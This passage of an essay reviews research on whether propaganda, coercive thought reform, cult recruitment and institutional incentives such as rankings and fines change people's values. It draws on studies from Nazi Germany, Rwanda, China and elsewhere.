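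Adena and colleagues also studied deportations of Jews between the establishment of the dictatorship and 1942, many of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* under the dictatorship. Both were more common where radio reception was better, but only in places with a history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured partly by pogroms during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. Where a sizable Jewish community had lived without such hostility, better reception went with fewer deportations and letters. If broadcasts had merely shown people that they could attack Jews without punishment, they should not have reduced deportations or letters anywhere. Adena and colleagues conclude that the broadcasts worked at least partly by convincing or repelling listeners.

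### Radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide in which soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi and described it as self-defence. Few people in the countryside read newspapers, so radio was most people's only source of news.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much RTLM, a radio station that incited genocide in Rwanda, increased participation in the violence. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in a nearly random pattern, so Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how much of each village could receive RTLM and compared this with the number of people courts later prosecuted for violence there. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage raised participation by 12 to 13%. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station,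 roughly 10% of all those prosecuted. Another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect.

Much of the station's effect on militia membership spread beyond the villages that could hear it. Coverage in neighbouring villages accounts for about 16,000 militia members, and coverage in their own villages for only 6,000. Interviews with perpetrators also suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spread among civilians outside the militias.

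It is hard to say what changed in these people's minds. The broadcasts may have increased hatred, but they also made clear that the government would not punish killers and that people could take their victims' property. Someone who already hated his neighbours, or simply wanted their land, could have acted on that information without any change in his values.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus questions the common view that radio sparked the genocide. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) also rejects the idea that radio was the main driver, but accepts that broadcasts set off certain attacks, particularly around the capital. This is more consistent with the 10% estimate than it may seem, because that estimate leaves 90% of participation to other causes. The estimate is also limited because it is based on who could have received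 RTLM rather than who listened.

### Growing up under a regime

The radio studies measure votes, letters and crimes from the years of the broadcasts. Researchers have to survey people decades later to find out whether propaganda has lasting effects.

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, compared antisemitism across birth cohorts using surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted someone as a committed antisemite if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s, and the rates were lower for people born before or after that decade. On a broader average of seven questions, the 1930s group scored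 0.35 points higher than everyone else, or roughly 0.3 SD. This gap is more than twice the largest effects in the X experiment, and it was measured more than fifty years after the regime fell.

Respondents are unlikely to have exaggerated their antisemitism to please an interviewer in the Germany of 1996. If anything, some of them hid it.

People born in the 1920s, who also grew up under the Nazis, held more negative views of Jews on average too. Among the men, though, committed antisemites were no more common than usual. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, so fewer of them lived to answer a survey. Fewer men of that generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity, which supports this explanation.

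They also tried to work out which part of Nazi propaganda was responsible. The number of radios, cinema seats and party members varied between towns, but none of these predicted how much more antisemitic the 1930s generation was. That leaves the schools and the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. The argument is by elimination because every German child went through the same system, so nobody can compare those who got more of it with those who got less. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat, and the surveys can't fully separate the effects of their lessons from those of the war.

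Adena and colleagues' finding that radio mattered is compatible with Voigtländer and Voth's finding that it didn't, because they studied different things. Broadcasts can win votes within a few weeks and, over years, encourage people to denounce their neighbours, without adding much to what children already learn every day at school.

China's textbook reform offers a cleaner test of schooling because it reached provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) identified how the government wanted the new books to change students, then looked for those changes. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, according to a 2014 draft by Cantoni and colleagues. They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one province switches to the new books in 2006 and another in 2008. The researchers compare students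 just before and after the switch in the first province, then subtract the change over the same years in the second, where everyone is still using the old books, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both provinces equally.

The reform often worked. According to the working-paper abstract quoted by Blattman, students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets and had different views about democracy in China. Some of these attitudes come close to values, since a view of democracy can shape many other judgements. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. However, the students all attended one elite university, where success depends on learning what textbooks contain. Both groups had grown up under the same government, so the study measures the effect of replacing one official curriculum with another, and the total effect of official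 schooling could be much larger. Xu (2025) describes a further reform in 2017 that unified the history textbooks, too late to affect these students.

Germany's division between 1945 and 1990 created a much larger difference, as one population lived under communism and the other under capitalism. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for the fact that East Germans might gain more from these policies. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to close.

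East and West Germans' preferences may take longer to converge. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that East Germans still favored redistribution more than West Germans did 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed. The gap also exists among people born after reunification, so East German parents seem to have passed their preferences on.

However, this difference may have little to do with propaganda. East Germans heard about the virtues of communism at school, but they also lived for decades under a state that gave them jobs and flats. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln acknowledge that simply getting used to a large public sector could explain the difference (quoted in NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*). If so, the East Germans' preference is also endogenous, like Ana's taste for lentils after a year in her canteen.

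### Censorship and the wish for information

Propaganda faces less competition when the state also blocks other sources. An experiment in Beijing suggests that, contrary to the usual view of censorship, the public may not want the information that censors block.

Between 2015 and 2017, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students free access to the uncensored internet. The sample was 1,800 students (Quartz, *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*). Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news. The researchers then encouraged some of the students to read such news for four months, partly by paying them $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. After the payments stopped, these students still spent 3.4 more minutes a week on major foreign news sites than students who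 had been given only access, according to Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. When the experiment ended, 23% of the newly exposed students paid $4.50 a month to keep the service.

The students who read foreign news also became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more likely to plan to leave. Lantern reports that access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all outcomes combined. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, this is a little over 0.2 standard deviations.

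Censorship seems to have changed the students' preferences as well as blocked their access to news. They didn't want the news when they could have had it for free, but many were willing to pay for it once they had tried it. Their initial lack of interest resembles an adaptive preference, since the news had long been out of their reach. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long treated censorship as a matter of supply, when demand for information also matters.

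Students passed on only a little of what they learned to others. Chen and Yang combined this weak spread with the low demand for foreign news in a simple model, and found that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored internet access. The result comes from students in Beijing, and other people might want foreign news more or less than they do. Most of the changes were also in beliefs or attitudes, not necessarily in values. A student who learns that growth is slowing and decides to study abroad may still care about the same things as before.

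### The sceptical case

In the 1940s, the first researchers to study election campaigns carefully found that most voters ended a campaign more convinced of their original views. Very few switched parties, and those who did had not seen more of the campaign than others. For decades afterwards, many scholars believed that mass communication had "minimal effects".

More recent experiments support them on elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact changes whom Americans vote for in general elections. The average effect was zero, as it was in nine further experiments they ran themselves. These results are compatible with the high persuasion rate for canvassing in New Haven, because those canvassers asked people to vote, not to change sides.

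A few people can respond to persuasion even when its average effect is zero. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find groups of voters who could be persuaded. Those groups stayed persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing targets by polls and intuition. By using experiments to choose its targets, Working America acted as an optimising agent, like the advertiser with two posters.

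In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier takes the sceptical argument much further, arguing that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail because people have what he calls open vigilance. They check whether a message fits what they already believe and whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and they reject the message when in doubt. Harkness (2020) summarises Mercier's view as being that successful demagogues either take up ideas that people already hold or rely on repression, and use propaganda more to signal power than to persuade.

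The German radio results fit part of this, since broadcasts backfired on listeners who disagreed with them. But people aren't equally vigilant. DellaVigna and Gentzkow review a study of stock analysts whose firms also want business from the companies they rate. Such analysts tend to recommend buying. Large investors ignored these recommendations, but small investors took them at face value. Independent television in Russia also had more effect on viewers who knew less about politics, and RTLM had more effect in Rwandan villages with less education. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier adds that humans didn't evolve among frequent messages from competing strangers, so even well-designed defences might not suit modern media.

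The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that crude propaganda works as a threat, which would explain why states spend so much on slogans even if the slogans don't persuade people. In a survey experiment described in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, he showed people in China messages from a real government campaign. The heavy-handed messages made them think worse of the regime, but also made them less willing to protest. By putting absurd slogans on every wall, a government shows that it is in control, and more absurd slogans show this more clearly. Huang expects this to keep a regime stable for a time while eroding its legitimacy, which becomes dangerous for the regime if its power weakens.

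Governments can also make propaganda that people enjoy. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* tested emotionally rousing nationalist videos from China. Viewers felt more hostile to foreigners, even five to seven days later, and were more likely to sign a petition asking Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. A week is short, though, and the videos probably strengthened feelings that many viewers already had. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) notes that such messages have spread into films, music and games, and that researchers know little about whether the new style attracts a larger audience or makes people like the government more.

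### What makes a change last

The most dramatic evidence is for indoctrination in youth, because people who were children under Nazism still differed from others in old age. But in the East German study, the gap between East and West Germans was widest among the oldest people, some of whom were adults when communism arrived. Adults may also change if the pressure lasts for decades, but neither study can separate the effect of a person's age from that of the length of their exposure.

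American campaigns achieve so little partly because neither party has a monopoly on what voters hear. A voter who hears from one party will soon hear from the other, and already knows a good deal about both. The Weimar government's 1930 broadcasts, which had a persuasion rate of 36.8%, came from stations that gave its most extreme opponents no airtime. But monopolies can be fragile. In Russia in 1999, every major television network but one supported the government party. Adena and colleagues report that the independent network's persuasion rate was only 10.2% for getting people to vote for the opposition, but 65% for getting them not to vote for the government party. A few months of paid quizzes changed the views of the Beijing students, who had lived under censorship all their lives.

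The effect of repetition is harder to assess because none of the natural experiments varied it separately. Schools repeat a message for years, but they also have authority over children and occupy most of their day. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that showing people the same advertisement again has less and less effect. A regime that repeats its message may gain more by making other views sound strange than by making its own more convincing.

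The finding that propaganda works better where it fits existing prejudice has the firmest support, because two research teams found it with different data. Voigtländer and Voth used votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912 to measure how prejudiced a town had been before the Nazis. People born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than other generations to be committed antisemites in towns where those parties had won no votes, and about 8 points more likely where the parties had won 10% of the vote. Nazi schooling therefore seems to have created some hatred even in towns with little earlier prejudice, and about twice as much in towns with more. Where the schooling had worked best, people born after 1975 were also more antisemitic than their town's earlier history would predict.

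## Coercion and control of a person's surroundings

Most people who hear propaganda still see friends and relatives who may disagree with it. A prison or a closed religious group can also cut people off from those friends and relatives, and punish anyone who resists. It isn't obvious that this should change what anyone values. An employer who threatens to sack anyone seen eating meat could stop staff from eating it at work, but the threat gives them no reason to care about animals.

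In the 1950s, several Americans released from Chinese prisons told reporters in Hong Kong that they had been spies, that they deserved their sentences and that their captors had treated them leniently. There was no evidence that they had spied, and they later described the prisons as brutal.

### Inside a reform cell

The Chinese Communist Party called its programme thought reform and used it in villages, schools and factories as well as prisons. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), divides the programme into confession, in which people renounce their past, and re-education, which remakes them in the Communist image. Lifton studied 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) draws on published accounts and interviews with 15 former prisoners.

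*Brainwashing*, by the psychologist Edgar Schein, describes the methods of a prison in Peking that produced most of the reported conversions. Suppose the police there arrest a missionary. They don't tell him the charge but treat his guilt as settled. He gets no letters and only Communist newspapers. Poor food, broken sleep and sometimes chains weaken him.

The worst pressure on the prisoner comes from his cellmates, several Chinese men who are further along in their own reform and believe the whole cell must wait for him to catch up. They abuse him day and night for refusing to confess, and he can't satisfy them because he doesn't know what they want to hear. If guards have chained his hands behind him, he also depends on his cellmates to feed him.

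Their accusations are hard to dismiss because they appeal to values he already holds, unselfishness and human equality. His accusers point out that he takes up too much room when he sleeps and that his mission employed Chinese people as houseboys. This resembles the moral piggybacking that Feinberg and colleagues found among students learning about meat.

After a while the prisoner may notice that some of his cellmates sincerely want to become better people, and start to like them. He then begins to see his past from their point of view, so that a letter he wrote home about a trip through farm country now seems to have given economic information to an enemy. His captors want him to judge things he really did by their standards, not to invent a crime. When he judges himself this way, the abuse gives way to help and friendship.

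In the prison camps of the Korean War, Chinese officers relied more on small concessions from prisoners. According to Global Dashboard, a blog that quotes Schein, the officers got prisoners to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, and then to share the list in a discussion group or a radio broadcast. Schein adds that the prizes in essay contests were food, and the most pro-Communist essay always won.

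### Schein's three stages

Schein and colleagues explain these changes with a model from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, in which a belief stays where it is because the forces for and against it balance. Someone may believe in always putting themselves first because their father did and because they fear exploitation, while guilt and a wish for friends pull the other way. Changing the belief takes three stages:

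- Unfreezing upsets the balance, so that the person feels a need to change. In the cell, exhaustion, humiliation and guilt did this.
- Changing gives the person a direction, through new information, arguments or people to imitate. The cellmates supplied all of these.
- Refreezing fits the new belief into the rest of the person's character and relationships, with the support of people whose opinion matters to them.

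The captors had little control over refreezing, because they expelled the Westerners from China after releasing them.

### How many kept the new views

Brainwashing was much less effective than the irresistible technique the word soon came to suggest. The journalist Edward Hunter, whose book *Brainwashing in Red China* came out in 1951, introduced the word into English. Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process, and calls lasting conversion rare. Lifton followed up with the 25 Westerners he studied three or four years after their release, and considered only one, a Jesuit priest, a truly successful convert. Most of the others had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest.

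The prisoners of war show how much people's behaviour can change while their beliefs stay the same. Estimates of the share of captured Americans who collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration, but according to Schein almost none converted ideologically.

Thought reform did change a few people's values. Schein and colleagues describe former prisoners who came home more concerned about the poor and less interested in money and success. They criticised American politics, but as far as the researchers could tell, none had transferred their loyalty to the Chinese Communists.

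Neither study can provide a reliable success rate, because the samples were small and Schein and colleagues looked for people who had either given way or resisted. The Westerners had also all left China, whereas a Chinese student who publicly denounced his father had to go on living among people who had heard him. Schein thought the programme might have worked better on the Chinese population, but when Mao invited criticism, a burst of it followed, which suggests that many people had only been conforming.

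Lifton believed that nobody who went through prison thought reform ever entirely lost the picture it gave them of the world and of themselves. This claim is harder to check than whether they still called themselves Communists, because it rests on his interpretation of their unconscious feelings.

### Acting first and believing afterwards

The psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance offers one explanation of how forced behaviour could change attitudes. According to the theory, people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting thoughts, such as "I oppose this policy" and "I have just argued for it". They can't undo what they did, so they may change their attitude to match.

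In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a long, dull task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but students who had lied for $1 needed another way to make sense of what they had done. If so, heavy pressure should change attitudes less than light pressure. For example, a prisoner who is forced to confess has little need to believe his confession, because the force already explains why he made it.

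Later experiments usually varied how free people felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. In nearly all the laboratories, the topic was a rise in the university's tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. One group wrote arguments for the increase after being reminded that they could refuse, a second group was simply told to write them, and a third wrote about other policies. The figures below are averages on scales from 1 to 9.

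| What students did | How free they felt to refuse | Support for the increase afterwards | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Reminding students that they were free had no detectable effect on their attitudes (−0.03 SD), but arguing for the increase shifted those attitudes by 0.26 SD compared with writing about other policies. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model reported an effect of 2.4 SD, with only ten people in each group.

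The evidence still supports one part of the theory, which is that people who argue for something they oppose move slightly towards it. But the students still strongly opposed higher fees afterwards, and those given less choice moved just as far. It is also unclear why they moved. Students who argued for the increase felt more conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as the theory predicts. But among students who argued for it by choice, those who felt more conflicted supported the increase less afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

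Critics objected that even the students who received an instruction felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that the comparison groups in nine earlier studies felt even freer, yet the researchers still reported support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove it. The replication also didn't vary payment, so it didn't directly test the $1 and $20 result. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the dispute, considers evidence from outside the laboratory, including research on military conscription and fraternity hazing. These settings are closer to a prison cell, but conscripts also make friends and hear arguments, so the effect of dissonance is hard to isolate.

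Being told to write an essay is much milder than thought reform, so we can't infer from the experiment whether prisoners believe what they confess. But the experiment does weaken the idea that pressure protects people's attitudes by giving them an excuse for complying.

### Recruitment without locked doors

The fear of brainwashing returned in the 1970s, when young people in Western countries began to join new religious movements. One of the best known was the Unification Church, founded by the Korean Sun Myung Moon, whose followers the press called Moonies. The sociologist Eileen Barker recalls that people commonly explained the conversions by saying these groups used irresistible and irreversible techniques. If they did, most people who attended the Church's workshops should have joined and stayed.

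*The making of a moonie* (Barker, 1984) reported a long study of the Church. Barker (2011) explains that she interviewed people chosen at random from a complete list of its British members, usually for eight hours or more each. She also lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups.

Of 1,000 people whom Unification Church members persuaded to attend an overnight programme in 1979, about 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a summary with less precise figures for two-day retreats, in which fewer than 25% joined for more than a week and 5% were still full-time members after a year. According to the same summary, fewer than one in 200 people who visited a centre were still in the movement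 two years later.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* found a similar pattern in the Church's 21-day workshop sequences. Of the participants, 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker ties to people outside the group than those who dropped out late, but they did not accept the Church's beliefs more strongly or feel closer to the group.

These figures show that the technique was not irresistible, but some researchers who study cults think 4% is remarkably high. They compare it with the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience came forward to commit themselves and then went back to their ordinary lives, whereas the Church's recruits became full-time missionaries. Leaving a workshop could also be difficult. One person who insisted on leaving after seven days at Barrytown, in New York State, recalled that the organisers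 promised to call a taxi and never did. When the visitor called one, the visitor's packed rucksack went missing.

The sociologist Stephen Kent argues that brainwashing is useful for keeping members, not for recruiting them. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* argues that psychological, social and material sanctions can help turn a person into a "highly deployable agent" of an organisation. Barker's recruitment figures can't settle this, because most of the people she counted left before the group controlled much of their lives. But at least half of those who joined for more than a week had left within two years. Leaving may be much harder after ten years in a closed group, since it can mean losing a home, a job and every friend at once. A person might then stay without believing anything the group teaches.

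### When compliance becomes conviction

Force seems to change values mainly by exposing people to other influences and removing whatever would counteract those influences. A threat can keep a missionary in a cell, but his cellmates have to persuade him. Schein and colleagues describe a Shanghai prison that forbade cellmates to talk to each other. The prisoners talked anyway, discovered that they all hated the authorities, and became better at resisting.

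Harshness could also backfire. Schein and colleagues suggest that a calm interrogator who seemed ready to hold a prisoner for decades had more influence than an angry one, who mostly provoked anger in return. They also suggest that people who had seen Communist brutality firsthand were harder to convince, and that young people without firm commitments were easier. These hypotheses rest on a handful of cases, but the finding about weak outside ties in the Unification Church fits them.

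Compliance is therefore most likely to become conviction when people work out the new view themselves, connect it to something they already value, hear it from people they have come to trust, and have lost touch with those who would argue against it. Whether the conviction lasts seems to depend partly on their surroundings after they leave. Some former prisoners dropped their new views within weeks, and others within a year. Lifton's Jesuit kept his for at least three and a half years among colleagues who all disagreed with him, but he had a long history of wholehearted conversions.

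While people are under pressure, it can be hard to tell whether they believe what they say or are only complying. Two prisoners might sign the same confession, one to get out and the other because he felt guilty. Even cellmates who watched each other all day had trouble telling the difference. "You could never tell who was play-acting and who wasn't," one former prisoner told Schein and colleagues.

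Some prisoners may not have known themselves whether they believed what they said. Several of the Americans who had praised their captors in Hong Kong later wondered how they could ever have believed it. They may have been sincere at the time, but their belief may have depended on the conditions of their imprisonment. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them in private, let them disagree safely and then wait several months, none of which is possible in a prison.

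## Institutional incentives and the numbers people come to care about

Prisons that set out to reform people have to isolate them and wear them down, but most institutions do much less. Employers pay bonuses, schools give grades and magazines publish rankings, usually without arguing for anything. People can respond to these without changing their values, but some seem to start caring about the number itself. A reward can also weaken the motive it was supposed to support.

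### Value capture

Suppose Ana's canteen app starts giving every lunch a green score based on its carbon emissions, and chicken scores better than cheese. Ana could then go through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. As Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, defines it, this has three steps:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape. Ana cares about animals, but hasn't worked out what this means for milk or leather.
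2. Her surroundings offer a simpler, explicit version of a value, usually a number. The app offers the green score.
3. She adopts that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life. Ana orders the chicken because it scores well, and thinks she has done the right thing.

Using a score doesn't by itself amount to value capture. If Ana looks at it only to choose between two vegetarian dishes, or stops every few months to ask whether it is helping animals, she is still acting on her own values. Value capture can also happen without changing how people describe their values. In what Nguyen calls application capture, Ana would still tell a friend that she cares about animals but would judge each lunch by its score, so a questionnaire about values would miss the change.

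Nguyen describes a couple who wore step counters on a European holiday and wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps. He also gives himself as an example. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he recalls taking up philosophy to think about the meaning of life, then writing papers that bored him to get into highly ranked journals.

Scores are attractive partly because they are clear. People can see from a score how well they are doing, and anyone can understand it, whereas it's hard to explain to others why an odd hobby matters so much. But institutions get this clarity by leaving out details that take local knowledge to understand. In an example Nguyen borrows from the historian Theodore Porter, people in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so a hide of poor soil was larger than a hide of good soil,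 and only people who knew the local soil could judge its size. An acre is the same size everywhere, so officials in a distant capital can keep records in acres without that knowledge.

### Why it might matter who sets the score

Nguyen argues that value capture can harm even people who choose it. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People tend to live better when their values suit their own personality and circumstances.
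2. They find such values by trial. They live by a value for a while, notice whether it leaves them absorbed or bored, and adjust it.
3. Institutions need measures that are the same for everyone and count only what is easy to record, so individuals can't adjust them.
4. In value capture, a person lives by such a measure as it stands.
5. That person has therefore handed over part of the work of governing their own life to an institution that knows little about them, and is likely to end up with values that suit them less well.

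Nguyen's experience of rock climbing illustrates the second step. He first tried to climb harder and harder routes, which made him miserable. He then looked for elegant routes and tried to climb them gracefully, and came home happy. Someone who exercises only to raise a step count may never find out that they would rather paddle a canoe, because canoeing adds no steps. Similarly, an applicant who simply picks the highest-ranked law school can avoid asking what they want from a legal career.

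In this argument, self-government matters because it produces better-fitting values. Nguyen is undecided about whether losing control of one's values is also bad in itself. He claimed that it was in an earlier draft of his paper, but dropped the claim because everyone gets many of their values from other people, and it is hard to say how much control autonomy requires.

Many people adopt simple goals freely, as when they buy step counters for motivation. Nguyen replies that this is like accepting a software licence, which people must accept whole or not at all. He is right that agreeing to a measure doesn't make it suit them. But his argument depends on how people's lives go, so it can fail in particular cases. A crude step goal may do more for someone who never exercises than a subtle idea of fitness that doesn't get them moving. Nguyen accepts that giving up subtlety for motivation is sometimes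 worthwhile.

The argument also works better for hobbies than for morality. If caring about animals makes Ana's family visits tense, she could adjust that value until she felt comfortable. The adjusted value would suit her better, but this wouldn't show she had been wrong to care.

Shared measures also allow large groups to cooperate and hold people to account. Nguyen agrees, and gives vaccination and cutting carbon emissions as cases where a common target is worth its drawbacks. He describes a campaign to defend the humanities at his university, which he would have liked to press for creative work. But the group needed demands that a changing set of representatives could track for years, so it settled on targets for the number of posts and the diversity of the staff. Even though the members set these targets themselves, the targets left out some of what he valued. He proposes "value federalism",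 in which people use large-scale measures where they need to coordinate and leave matters such as fitness or music to individuals and small groups.

In his 2026 book, *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scoring systems that spoil people's work are so enjoyable in games. According to a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, also called *The Score*, players are in charge in a way that employees are not. Players can care about winning for an evening, enjoy the struggle and then stop, but an employee who ignores performance targets may be fired. Nguyen therefore advises only that people keep some distance from a number and change the scoring where they have the power. A writer who needs subscribers, for example, can still be willing to lose a few. Nguyen now lets the students in one of his classes design their own grading system.

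The book also credits measures with benefits. It describes how counts of arrests and closed cases exposed corruption and bias in New York's police, until officers learned to improve their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. Nguyen admits he learned this story from a television drama, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

### The law school rankings

The most detailed evidence for value capture comes from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder began qualitative research on rankings in 2003, according to the Obermann Center (2013). They interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members and studied online discussions among law school applicants.

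According to Nguyen's summary of the research, law schools had different missions before the rankings. Some trained academics or corporate lawyers, and others served poor communities nearby. Applicants read about these missions, visited schools and asked themselves what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. The ranking formula depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. Schools that put their effort into something else fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools eventually gave up their distinctive missions, and most applicants let the rankings dominate their choice.

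The schools could have done all this without changing their values. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that most had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank and that many spent heavily on improving it. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* adds that most educators resent the rankings but can't risk ignoring them. This looks like public compliance, as when a prisoner signs a confession to get out. Nguyen accepts that law school administrators may only have been responding to incentives.

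He thinks the applicants are a clearer case. Some had a practical reason to care about rank, since employers do, but Espeland and Sauder report that most seemed to care about it directly. This is harder to establish than the change in the schools, because people who discuss their applications online may be unusually preoccupied with rankings, and wanting "the best school" is difficult to separate from wanting a good job. A better test would be to offer applicants two schools with identical job prospects and see whether they still preferred the higher-ranked one.

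Efforts to raise a score are harder to explain as gaming when they bring no material reward. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and its creators warned that it was a gross simplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments became very keen to rise in it anyway, although no money or other concrete benefit depended on their position. They may still have wanted the prestige.

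The way deans respond to rankings can affect what students come to value, even if every dean privately despises the rankings. An applicant with a vague wish to help poor clients now has fewer schools that would help turn that wish into a career.

### The day-care fines

Institutions can also affect people's motives by putting a price on their behaviour. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. The contract didn't say what would happen to those parents.

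For four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
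|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first four weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, last four weeks of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Ten centres is a small sample, but the six were chosen at random and lateness held steady at the other four, so it is unlikely that something else caused the rise.

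Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and can't decide between them. One is that parents may have learned from the fine how strict the manager was. Before it, they didn't know what she would do if they were late too often, and she might have excluded their child. Afterwards, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. Ending the fine didn't make her seem any stricter, so they had no reason to become punctual again.

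Alternatively, parents may have stopped seeing the teacher's time as a favour they shouldn't abuse and, once lateness had a price, felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. This explains the rise well, but to explain why lateness stayed high, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that people go on treating something as a commodity after its price is removed.

Neither explanation requires a change of values. In one, parents have a new belief about the manager. In the other, they may still think it wrong to exploit a kind person, but no longer see the teacher's waiting as kindness. The study counted only late pickups, so it can't show that parents cared less about other people's time. To show that, researchers would have to find them being less considerate elsewhere, for example at their child's next school.

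The result may also depend on the setting. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a 2019 conference paper, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people online and asked how late they would expect to be. The fine reduced expected lateness, and people's moral view of lateness didn't shift in the way the second explanation predicts. But people imagining a fine may give the answer that seems sensible, so the study doesn't overturn the evidence from how parents in Haifa behaved.

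### When payment weakens or strengthens other motives

Economists call it crowding out when an incentive weakens a motive such as generosity or duty. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments that could test for this. In one, 192 German students decided how much to contribute to a common pot. Contributing 25 units would have earned each student the most, but they gave 37 on average. The researchers then offered a large bonus to the highest contributor. The average contribution rose to 53, but purely selfish students would now have given 50. The students' generosity, measured as what they gave beyond their own interest, therefore fell from 12 units to 3.

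Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give several reasons why this happens. An incentive can reveal that an employer distrusts the staff or wants to exploit them. It can make a situation look like business, where selfishness is acceptable. It can make people feel controlled, and they may resist. It can also change how people acquire preferences, which would make the effect last.

An effect counts as lasting if it continues after the incentive ends. Only 18% of the experiments gave evidence of a lasting effect. In one, Swiss students who had played under an incentive scheme contributed 26% less after it ended than students who had never experienced it. In another, the University of Zurich matched some students' donations to a fund for needy students. Those students gave more while the matching lasted, but were less likely to give at all afterwards. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes are cautious about these results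 because an experiment lasting a few hours can't reveal much about how people acquire values over years, and other explanations are possible.

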